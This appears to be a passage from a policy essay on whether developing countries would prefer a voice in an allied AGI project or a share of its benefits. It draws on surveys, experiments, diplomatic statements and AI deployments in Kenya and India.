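### Sharing control over foreign money

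An AGI project that offered benefits would be more like a foreign donor than a world government. Between November 2022 and April 2023, researchers asked 1,459 Indians to compare hypothetical agreements in which a foreign country would pay for climate projects in India. In August 2022, they had asked 2,006 Americans about similar agreements from the donor's side. The agreements varied in who would receive the grants, who would monitor the spending and what conditions came with the money, among other terms.

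Indians were least supportive of agreements that gave all the grants to companies from the donor country. When the grants were split between those companies and Indian ones, support was statistically indistinguishable from support for giving everything to the Indian government or to Indian companies. Americans liked an even split about as much as giving everything to American companies. Splitting the grants was therefore acceptable to both publics, which matters because the founders of an AGI project would also have to persuade their own voters.

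Indians also preferred any kind of monitoring to none. Joint monitoring by the Indian and donor governments was the most popular, though monitoring by Indian agencies was also popular.

Shared control over delivery falls somewhere between representation and a delivered benefit. Suppose an AGI project let an Indian company run the project's diagnostic model in Indian data centres, while auditors from India and the project checked how well it worked. The company would earn money and its engineers would gain experience, which are delivered benefits. If the Indian auditors found that the model misread scans from rural clinics, they could also have it withdrawn. That is real power over something that affects Indians, but it would not give India a vote on whether the project should train a more capable model or whether Pakistan was in good standing.

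Indians may have preferred sharing grants simply because they wanted Indian firms to get some of the money, so that preference does not show that they wanted control. Their preference for monitoring is better evidence of that, because monitoring earns those firms nothing. But they liked joint monitoring best, so they do not seem to have wanted exclusive control. They may have thought two governments would catch more waste than one.

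Some of the other terms also bear on what an AGI project might offer:

- Setting aside part of the money for people harmed by climate change or by the switch to clean energy had one of the largest positive effects. A fund for workers who lose their jobs to the project's models might be similarly popular.
- A requirement to improve gender equality raised support, while requirements on the rights of religious minorities or on trade made no clear difference. Indians did not object to every condition, though none of these would have stopped India from developing a technology of its own.
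- Support rose with the share of other developing countries that had accepted similar transfers (10%, 50% or 90%). The first few countries to accept the founders' terms might make it easier for others to follow.
- Indians preferred projects that cut emissions to projects that helped India adapt to a warmer climate, although Indian officials had been asking donors to give adaptation more priority. Founders who relied on a government's list of requests could misjudge what its citizens want.

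The Indian respondents were online and, on average, richer and better educated than the population. A farmer facing drought might well put adaptation first.

### Allies and democracies as donors

A further experiment varied the foreign country instead of the agreement. Both Indians and Americans preferred a partner with a strong economy, but they cared much more about whether it was an ally and a democracy. So Indians judge a transfer partly by who offers it, and would welcome the same money less from an adversary.

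This is fairly good news for MacAskill's design in India. All nine of Forethought's proposed founders are democracies, and three of them (the United States, Japan and Australia) already work with India in the Quad security partnership. But countries differ in whom they consider allies, so a list of founders that reassures Indians might worry Pakistanis.

People could have at least two reasons for preferring allies. They may think an ally is less likely to cut off the money. A binding contract could then provide some of the same assurance, and even an unfriendly supplier might become acceptable if its promise were strong enough. Or they may not want their country to be indebted to an adversary at all, which no contract would change.

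The result also doesn't show that Indians would prefer a club of allies to a universal institution, because they were choosing among single donors and the UN was not an option. In the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, which did include the UN, it did better than the United States.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Opinion polls cover more developing countries than the experiments do, and some reach people who are not online. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. It asked them, and people in 17 other countries, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively.

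Trust in the United States to regulate the use of AI was higher in several Global South countries than in most of Europe. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, at least six in ten people in Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States to do so, as did at least half in Indonesia and South Africa. Among Americans, 44% did. The median across all 25 countries was 37% for the United States, 53% for the EU and 27% for China.

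Kenyans, Nigerians, South Africans and Indonesians were also more likely to trust China than to distrust it. Most Kenyans, Nigerians and Indonesians trusted the EU as well, but no more than about a third of people did in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. Kenyans might therefore be friendly to an American-led project but just as friendly to a Chinese rival, and including European countries in the project might not win over Latin Americans.

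Pew's 2026 survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the US on AI. None of these places was in the 2025 survey, so the difference from that year's results may not reflect a change in opinion. It does show how much findings about "the Global South" depend on which countries are surveyed.

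People in many countries trust their own authorities most. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI, the highest share in the survey, and 71% had a lot of trust. About two-thirds or more of people in Indonesia and South Africa trusted their own countries to regulate it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* similarly reports that 76% of Indonesians trusted their government, compared with 31% of Americans.

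Indians' high trust in their own government makes a ban on national frontier training harder to defend there, because the ban would override the authority they trust most. Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Indians also wanted international rules. The two views are compatible if people expect their government to help write those rules. The Indian government could not do that if it had no say over the AGI project.

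These answers probably reflect people's general opinion of a country more than knowledge of its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, according to a summary of the survey in The Living Library. People can also trust the United States to regulate AI effectively without thinking it has the right to regulate AI in Kenya.

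### What people expect from AI

People in developing countries are often hopeful about AI. In a Gallup poll, optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). More people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of those countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In ten countries in Africa and South Asia, young people seemed more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives (allAfrica, 2026, *What Will AI Do for Us?*).

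Ipsos' *AI Monitor* found that at least two in three people in every country it surveyed in 2026 thought AI's benefits outweighed its harm to the environment. People in Indonesia, South Africa and Colombia were especially likely to put progress first, although they were also among the most worried about the environment. Ipsos cautions that its Indian sample is mostly urban and better off.

Pew's 2026 results are gloomier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, although concern about AI in general was more common in high-income countries. The polls are consistent with each other, since a student in Lagos can enjoy using a chatbot, expect it to help with finding work, and still think that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

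Hope about AI helps an offer of benefits, because hopeful people are more likely to want access to AI and, in most countries, trust foreign regulators more. In Brazil, 58% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. But high hopes are easier to disappoint, and people who expect AI to take jobs and widen inequality may want some protection from the project's effects, which access to its models would not provide.

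### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies offered people a choice between a vote in an AI project and a share of its benefits. Some come close to testing one side of that choice. For example, a conjoint experiment in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China varied the economic effects and ethical features of AI systems, and both strongly affected whether people wanted to restrict or ban them. It did not test views on who should control the systems.

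In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), people in eight countries, including Argentina, India, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, chose between imaginary societies that differed in personal income, public healthcare, safety, free elections and other features. The choices can be used to estimate how much income people would give up for elections. The experiment varies both voice and benefits, but only at the level of a single country. A version about an AGI project could replace income with guaranteed access to models, and elections with a seat on the project's board.

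| Study | Does it vary representation? | Does it vary benefits? | Is it about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | No, only whether governments or firms write the rules, and at what level | No, only whether the rules aim at safety or innovation | Yes, regulation |
| Gallego and colleagues | Yes, the number of countries and who leads the drafting | No | Yes, international agreements |
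| Ghassim and Pauli | Yes, elections or other citizen participation | Partly, a focus on global problems | No |
| Climate transfers to India | Partly, who monitors the spending | Yes, who receives the grants and compensation | No |
| AI systems in five countries | No | Yes, economic effects | Yes, individual systems |
| Adserà and colleagues | Yes, free elections at home | Yes, income and healthcare | No |

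No published experiment appears to vary both representation and delivered benefits for an AI project, in the Global South or anywhere else. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked Americans who should govern AI. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. This is encouraging for an allied project's support in the United States, but that country would own half of the project, so the result may not hold in the Global South.

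The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey about sharing the wealth that AI creates. The survey reached 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country, which is far too few to compare Kenyans with Indians.

The missing experiment could be fairly small. If 1,459 people each judged eight proposals, as in the Indian climate study, researchers could estimate the effect of a vote, or of guaranteed access, to within roughly two percentage points, and how far one replaces the other to within about four. Describing the project to people who have heard little about AI would be harder. They may accept access alone if they imagine a better chatbot, but want a vote as well if they imagine a system that could do most paid work.

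## What officials say and what governments sign

Ministers and diplomats, not citizens, would decide whether a country accepted an allied AGI project's terms, probably on the advice of business leaders, researchers and campaigners. These groups know more about international bodies than the public does. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports that about 62% of the elites surveyed in five countries correctly answered three factual questions about the UN Security Council, the IMF and Amnesty International, compared with 20% of the general population.

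### A survey of 860 elites

Verhaegen and colleagues surveyed 860 people between October 2017 and August 2019, including 108 to 124 in each of Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. The other 138 worked at a global level, for example in international organisations or multinational companies. About half of the respondents were politicians or officials, and the rest held leading positions in business, civil society, the media or research. They rated their confidence in the IMF, the UN climate convention and the UN Security Council from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). The average was about 1.5 for the IMF and the Security Council and 1.8 for the climate convention.

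Respondents also rated how satisfied they were with each organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness. They were asked too how much influence their country had over its decisions and how much their country benefited from them. The table shows how well each answer predicted confidence after allowing for the others. A figure of 0.16 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on that question had confidence 0.16 standard deviations higher on average. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

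| Respondent's view | IMF | Climate convention | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with its democracy | 0.04 | 0.14* | 0.20* |
| Satisfied with its effectiveness | 0.13* | 0.15* | 0.19* |
| Satisfied with its fairness | 0.47* | 0.28* | 0.20* |
| Own country has influence | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Own country benefits | 0.07* | 0.16* | 0.16* |

Elites' satisfaction with the IMF's fairness predicted their confidence in it far better than anything else did. Predicted confidence was 0.8 for those completely dissatisfied with its fairness and 2.5 for those completely satisfied. But these answers do not separate views of the IMF's procedures from views of its performance. An official who calls the IMF unfair may mean that rich countries have most of the votes, or that its loan conditions hurt the poor.

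The questions about influence and benefit come closer to the choice between representation and delivered benefits. Elites had more confidence in an organisation if they thought their country benefited from it, but not if they thought their country had influence in it. Verhaegen and colleagues conclude that stressing states' chances to influence decisions would not necessarily win an organisation much more support from elites.

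This looks like good evidence for the benefit-only offer, but it has several weaknesses. The analysis controls for satisfaction with fairness and democracy, and influence may affect confidence through that satisfaction. A South African official who resents the country's weak position at the IMF would probably also call the IMF unfair, and the analysis would then attribute the official's distrust to unfairness rather than to the lack of influence. The same problem affects benefits, though, and perceived benefit seems to have been at least as closely related to satisfaction as perceived influence was. An analysis without these controls would therefore probably not have put influence ahead of benefit.

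As in any ordinary survey, cause and effect are hard to separate. For the IMF, the estimates for influence and benefit are also too close to rank. Perceived influence differs from a formal vote, since an official might value the country's seat on a board while admitting that the seat gives it little influence.

Politicians and officials answered much as the whole sample did. Perceived benefit predicted their confidence in all three organisations, but predicted other elites' confidence only in the climate convention and the Security Council. Brazilians, Filipinos and South Africans made up 43% of the sample, but each national group was too small for Verhaegen and colleagues to test influence and benefit country by country, so the survey can't be used to tell whether Brazilian officials weigh the two differently from German ones.

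Average confidence differed between countries. Brazil, the Philippines and South Africa each share a seat on the IMF's executive board with other countries, which resembles a small country pooling its vote with its neighbours'. Elites in the Philippines and South Africa still had particularly low confidence in the IMF, although they might have had even less without a shared seat. Confidence in the Security Council was particularly high in Russia, which has a veto there, and particularly low in South Africa, which has sought a permanent seat. This fits the idea that elites care about formal power, but American elites did not have particularly high confidence in the Council, even though the United States also has a veto.

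The sample was not random, so the results describe these 860 people and not elites in general. All the national respondents came from countries that belonged to the organisations they were judging, and none had to say how they would regard a powerful body that had left their country out.

### Interviews in Indonesia, India and Brazil

Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues (2026) interviewed people specifically about AI for a more recent study, *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS*, a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They interviewed five people about each of Indonesia, India, Brazil and Singapore. To find them, the students emailed about 200 experts, chosen for their roles in government, business, research and civil society, and asked those who agreed to suggest others. Few of the 20 interviewees were serving officials. One was Eugênio Garcia, Brazil's technology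 ambassador.

The students asked about national priorities, the capacity to govern AI, dependence on foreign technology and the role of regional organisations. They did not ask anyone to choose between a say in AI governance and access to AI. The interviews can still show which problems people raised when describing their country's position.

Most of those problems were material. Arun Sharma, a digital specialist at the World Bank, said that India could not have sovereignty without the right to obtain advanced chips. Rafael Zanatta, who helped draft Brazil's data protection law, pointed out that Brazil has no big AI companies and that the practical meaning of digital sovereignty is unclear. Gita Wirjawan, a former Indonesian trade minister, said that Indonesia generates about 1,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person and that a country needs about 10,000 for serious AI development.

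Interviewees had little enthusiasm for the seats their countries already had. Two Indonesians described AI work in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional body, as largely symbolic, and Brazilians saw little influence from BRICS. This is discouraging for Adan and colleagues' proposal to give small countries a voice through stronger regional bodies. A seat in an AGI project might still seem more worthwhile, because the project would control a technology that its members badly want, and neither ASEAN nor BRICS does.

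The study has five interviews per country, and about nine in ten of the people approached did not take part, so it cannot measure how common any opinion is among officials. Bernhardt and colleagues also label some interviewees inconsistently. They attribute the remark about chips to Sharma in one place and elsewhere to a participant who is not on their list.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments also show some of their priorities in the texts they sign. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in a developing country. The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration.

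India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers in its published text of the New Delhi Declaration on AI: 90 countries, the European Union, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other sources give lower figures, with 81 in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, 86 in Business Today (2026), and 88 in an official release. These were probably early counts that missed later signatories.

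All nine countries that Forethought proposes as founders are on the list, as are China, Russia, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. All 27 members of the European Union endorsed the text, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Argentina and Malawi are not on the list. A missing name does not prove that a government objected, since only about 118 countries attended. But with so many names missing, the Declaration is a poor guide to what "the Global South" wants, especially in Africa.

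The Declaration's endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop and use AI for their citizens. They also support open-source applications "where appropriate". Their only promise on sovereignty is to respect it while working towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity. The Declaration calls for international cooperation but contains nothing on how countries should share decisions about AI, including votes, seats or the representation of developing countries.

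The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the part that comes closest to offering benefits. "Democratic" here means spreading AI widely, not voting. The Charter is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen countries' AI industries and institutions. The endorsers describe it as voluntary and non-binding. They only "take note of" it, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without necessarily approving it.

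Nothing else in the Declaration is binding either. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages. No government promises a quantity of compute, a sum of money or a date, so a country that received nothing would have no clause to cite. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, calls the commitments minimal and "operationally thin" in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, and regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers.

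These weaknesses may be why the United States endorsed the Declaration. The American government had refused to sign the declaration from the previous summit, in Paris. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the United States totally rejected the global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign of some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The United States would probably not have signed if the Declaration had included a clause giving developing countries a share in decisions. The lack of any mention of representation may therefore reflect what the American government would accept more than what the Kenyan or Indonesian government wanted.

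At the same summit, the Americans promoted the American AI Exports Program, which resembles a benefit-only offer. Foreign governments can use it to build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. Local companies could supply part of the system, volunteers from a new US Tech Corps would help install it, and several American agencies would help finance it. Buyers would get no say over how American companies develop their models. Unlike the benefit-only offer, this is a sale, and Brookings mentions no guarantee that supply would continue.

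### The Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to hold an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that every country now had a seat at the table. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, said that the Dialogue gave every government "an equal seat" and that developing countries would take part with full standing, not as observers.

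Countries had equal seats in the Dialogue, but those seats gave them little power. In the main government session, an ordinary speaker for a country had three minutes before the organisers switched off the microphone, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Countries can use the Dialogue to exchange experience and look for common approaches, but it does not decide who gets chips or which models companies may release. Like the seat-only offer, it gave countries a recognised place without guaranteed access to anything, but it did not give them the vote on an actual project that the offer included.

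Developing countries used this platform mainly to ask for resources. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The Group of 77 (2026) described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and listed four areas for action, in this order:

1. Building lasting capacity in universities, regulators and public administrations, along with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure.
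2. Arranging voluntary finance for this work.
3. Using the Dialogue to connect policy discussions with practical help.
4. Improving coordination across the UN.

The group said that the meeting's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships, not on the number of meetings or statements. That is a test of delivered benefits, but the group also argued that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it, and called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. A project run by nine countries could provide this access, and the group could still consider it the wrong body to govern AI.

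The order of requests was different in April, when governments were planning the Dialogue. At a consultation in New York, the Group of 77 (2026) first asked the organisers to help representatives of developing countries attend, including with travel costs. By July the delegations were attending, and the group was asking for finance and technology. Governments may simply ask first for whatever they lack at the time, so the July list is weak evidence that they would have given up their places in return for what was on it.

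The most direct statement about legitimacy comes from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues that discussions of AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South can participate substantively and has an equal voice. By this standard, no amount of benefits could replace representation. The seat-only offer would also fall short, because a minor vote is not an equal voice.

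Most of the South Centre's seven recommendations concern what countries would receive or control. The list begins with control over national data, followed by finance, training, technology transfer, open-source AI and freedom to regulate. Participation in setting standards and safety rules comes last, though the order may not be a ranking, especially since the demand for an equal voice comes before the list. The South Centre also warned that access does not amount to inclusion if countries lack the capability to use it.

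The two organisations differed over how firm the promises should be. The Group of 77 asked for "voluntary" finance, which donors could withdraw. The South Centre wanted technology transfer to be mandatory, which would bring it much closer to an entitlement. Guterres told the meeting that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would spread skills, data and affordable computing power.

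Two civil-society coalitions went further than either in a joint statement, which CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) summarises. The forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the alliance is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They complained of "neocolonial structures" and called for a halt to the sale and use of AI systems that gravely threaten human rights, such as social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They also wanted a binding UN treaty on transnational companies. Both are demands for protection from AI, which does not fit easily under representation or delivered benefits. A government might press for it whether or not it had a vote or a share of the compute.

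The coalitions also want richer countries to bear more responsibility for helping poorer ones, as in climate agreements. They propose a "CERN for AI", a global public computing facility that would support a network of research centres and give access to researchers from developing countries. Advocates of an allied AGI project sometimes cite CERN as a precedent too, but the coalitions' version would be a public resource for the world rather than a strategic asset of its members. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that the coalitions want fairer sharing of benefits and decision-making power.

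The meeting's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. The extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, one of which includes countries' need for "capacity, not access alone". The co-chairs were more cautious than the Group of 77 about the UN's role, calling it a "distinctive convening platform" rather than "the most legitimate" forum. Governments that want AI governed elsewhere could accept the weaker phrase.

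### Voice, access or ownership

The table codes the requests in the Declaration and the three main statements. "Voice" means a share in decisions about AI. "Access" means the use of AI, or help in obtaining the means to build it. "Ownership" means control over data, infrastructure or models.

| Text (2026) | Voice | Access | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | No | Yes: cheaper AI resources | No |
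| Group of 77 in Geneva | Yes: all countries should help to govern AI | Yes: training, finance, technology | Partly: the capacity to develop and adapt AI |
| South Centre | Yes: an equal voice | Yes: finance, technology transfer | Yes: national control of training data |
| Civil-society coalitions | Yes: shared decision-making power | Yes: public computing facilities | Yes: locally led infrastructure and models |

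Some of these judgements are debatable. The Declaration's support for open-source AI could count as ownership, because a government can keep and modify a model it has downloaded. The Group of 77's request for "policy space" could count as ownership or as voice. Four texts are also far too few for meaningful percentages.

Even so, Southern organisations ask for both voice and access in all three of their statements. Only the Declaration, which the United States and the other proposed founders also signed, includes a request for access alone. The speeches in Geneva five months later show that developing countries were still interested in representation, though someone who read only the Declaration might conclude otherwise.

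Governments emphasize ownership more in what they write for their own citizens. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, Brazil's national AI plan calls for less dependence on foreign suppliers and proposes a "sovereign cloud". Singapore is developing its own AI systems for security and defence. A government with such plans might regard a guaranteed supply of foreign AI as only a stopgap.

### What a signature reveals

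A signature on a voluntary text is weak evidence of a government's priorities because signing requires so little. The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration without changing its mind about global governance, and Malawi would have lost nothing by signing. Sending a delegation requires somewhat more. More countries went to Geneva, where the main attraction was a place in a discussion, than to New Delhi, where there were investments to discuss. This difference is weak evidence of how much they value a seat, because most countries already have diplomats in Geneva and the UN meeting was open to every member by right.

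Governments also choose their words for their audience. The Group of 77 was addressing possible donors shortly before the Secretary-General was to make recommendations on a new fund, so its diplomats had good reason to stress finance. In a negotiation over voting rights, they would have reason to stress equality. A joint statement must also suit members as different as India and Tuvalu, which would fall into separate groups under Cai and Guan's four types of state. Such a statement tends to include something for every member and omit what each would sacrifice.

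A government's request for both a say and resources does not show which it would give up. Some recent decisions required a greater sacrifice than signing a document, but none of them isolates this choice. Kenya suspended its large data centre project to protect its electricity supply, not to gain a say. Indonesia is applying to join the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and Bernhardt and colleagues report that this is one reason it is aligning its AI rules with the OECD's. Accepting rules that others wrote is a real concession, but membership would bring Indonesia both a seat in the organisation and economic advantages, so the application doesn't show which it values more.

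Buying American AI under the new export programme would not settle the question either. A government can install American chips and still demand an equal voice at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It would face a harder choice if the sale came with a political condition, for instance if Washington offered cheap chips only to countries that left the AI organisation that China initiated in July. A founding member would then have to decide whether its seat was worth more than the chips. Its choice would still need careful interpretation, because it might take the chips out of fear of the United States or keep the seat for the sake of Chinese investment.

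## What AI has delivered in developing countries so far

At the Geneva dialogue, developing countries asked mainly for training, finance and technology. The founders of an AGI project could promise much of this. AI already reaches some clinics, farms and offices in poorer countries, so researchers can check part of that promise against experience. However, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that concrete evidence of AI's impact on the developing world has been scant. It reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. All of this evidence also comes from systems far weaker than AGI, so it is a better guide to whether benefits arrive, and who controls them, than to how large they could become.

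### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool built into its electronic records. As the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes, without the patient's name, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer may ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

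*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

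Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The physicians also judged care from the officers' notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make their care look better even if they treat patients the same way.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for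 clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial did not show that the tool helped patients recover, though it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, but detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The officers' notes did improve, and reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in them. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

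A case can also matter a great deal to one family without noticeably changing an average. In Michigan Public (2026), a Penda officer named Njeri says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

Officers ignored much of the tool's advice. Reviewers in the trial examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases, and the reviewers thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

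Officers sometimes accepted bad advice too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version. It found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records, and officers included more than half of these recommendations in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

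Penda is a favourable place to test such a tool. Before it used a language model, it had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% through simple automatic reminders and other quality improvement work. A rural public clinic might have more errors to prevent, but it might also have no electronic records for the model to read. Guaranteed access to a model would be worth little to such a clinic until somebody paid for computers, an internet connection and training.

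### Rain forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest delivery so far was of AI monsoon forecasts, sent to Indian farmers by text message. A farmer who sows at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so it helps to know when the continuous monsoon rains will start locally. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of that date to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* says the forecasts provided up to four weeks' notice.

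*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model based on past rainfall. The statistical model accounts for whether the rains have started yet, which every farmer can see. In one region, the historical pattern alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by that date, accounting for the delay raises the chance to 42%.

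A forecast therefore has to beat the farmer's own updated guess, not just the historical average. At longer range, the AI models alone could not do this, but the combined system could. Its one-week-ahead forecasts improved on the updated guess by about 15% on a standard measure of accuracy. In 2025 the system also correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance.

It is less clear what farmers did with the forecasts. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that between 31% and 52% of recipients surveyed by call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar had adjusted their planting decisions, mostly by changing when they sowed or how they prepared the land. Farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year, so a survey of recipients alone cannot show how many would have done so without the forecasts. Precision Development's *Scaling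 farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in an earlier round of forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, 90% of those surveyed found the information useful for planting.

Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast's value can be measured by whether farmers change their decisions. A cautious farmer may buy hardier seed with a lower expected yield if there is a risk of drought. If the drought never comes, the harvest will be smaller, but the farmer's choice was still right. This is a good reason not to judge forecasts by one season's profits. Their evidence of changed decisions would be more convincing with a comparison group that received no messages, though they cite earlier randomised experiments in which forecasts did change farmers' decisions.

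The World Bank reports that AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, attributes the savings to farmers changing their behaviour in response to specific risks. The $560 figure is the upper end, so a typical farmer presumably saved less.

India is not a member of the European weather centre and had no vote on how the centre built its model. Agri Times' *Government Pilots AI Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing* reports that the combined system was open-source, so India could still use the model. India therefore received a large benefit without representation. But the centre does not forbid India from building its own weather models, so India had little reason to ask for a vote. It would have a much stronger reason if an AGI project banned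 it from training rival systems.

### Use, prices and languages

Many people in developing countries already use AI without any agreement between governments. In a World Bank survey of small firms across six developing economies, one in five used chatbots, only modestly below the share in the United States. Most of those users relied on chatbots for simple tasks such as searching for information, writing and translating.

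The poorest countries are much further behind. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, although about one in twelve of the world's people live there. It also reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline. Free access to a project's models would not help them unless the project also paid for internet connections or worked through people who are online, such as Penda's clinical officers.

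Prices matter less to an organisation than to an individual. Few people in the poorest countries can afford a ChatGPT Plus subscription, but Penda can spread a small charge over many patients. At 4 cents a visit and about 1,000 visits a day, the model would cost Penda around $15,000 a year. An AGI project that gave Penda the same model free would save it only that much, probably less than it spends on the staff who maintain the system. For the benefit-only offer to be worth much more, the project would have to provide something Penda could not buy, such as a far better model or guaranteed supply.

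Models also work less well in settings unlike those they were trained on. The World Bank finds that AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after allowing for income. In Nigeria, a medical system trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions justified. Penda's earlier tool once misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

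Adapting an AI system to local conditions can be cheap. Rori, a mathematics tutor designed in Ghana for basic phones and weak connections, teaches by text message. The World Bank credits it with nearly a full year of extra learning for as little as $5 per student. Small models can also run offline on ordinary devices, and the Bank expects most developing countries to gain more from such tools than from building large models.

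Downloadable models make this adaptation easier because governments can adjust them to their own languages. Many of the best, including DeepSeek, come from China. Their availability weakens the bargaining position of an allied project that mainly offers paid access to a model kept on its own servers.

### Renting or owning computing power

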